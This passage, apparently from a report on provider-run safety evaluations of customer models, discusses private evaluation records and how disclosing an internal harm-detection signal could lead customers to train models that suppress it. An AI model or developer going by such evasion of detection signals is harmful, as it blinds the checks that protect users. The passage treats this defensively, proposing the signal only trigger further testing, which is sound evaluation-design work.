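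Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces and keeps only the result of whether a model is deployable. This protects the customer, but it leaves no detailed record for finding out why a check failed or for recalibrating it. A provider could ask some customers for permission to keep more detailed records, or calibrate on public datasets, which may differ from what customers upload.

An honest customer who fails a check will also want to know why. If the provider says that a particular internal signal was too high, customers may train later models to lower that signal, which can make it less useful for detecting harm. The provider can often avoid this by using the signal only to decide when to test further, and showing the customer the harmful answers that the testing found. This reveals a few test questions, which the provider can replace, and gives the customer a reason they can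 check for themselves.
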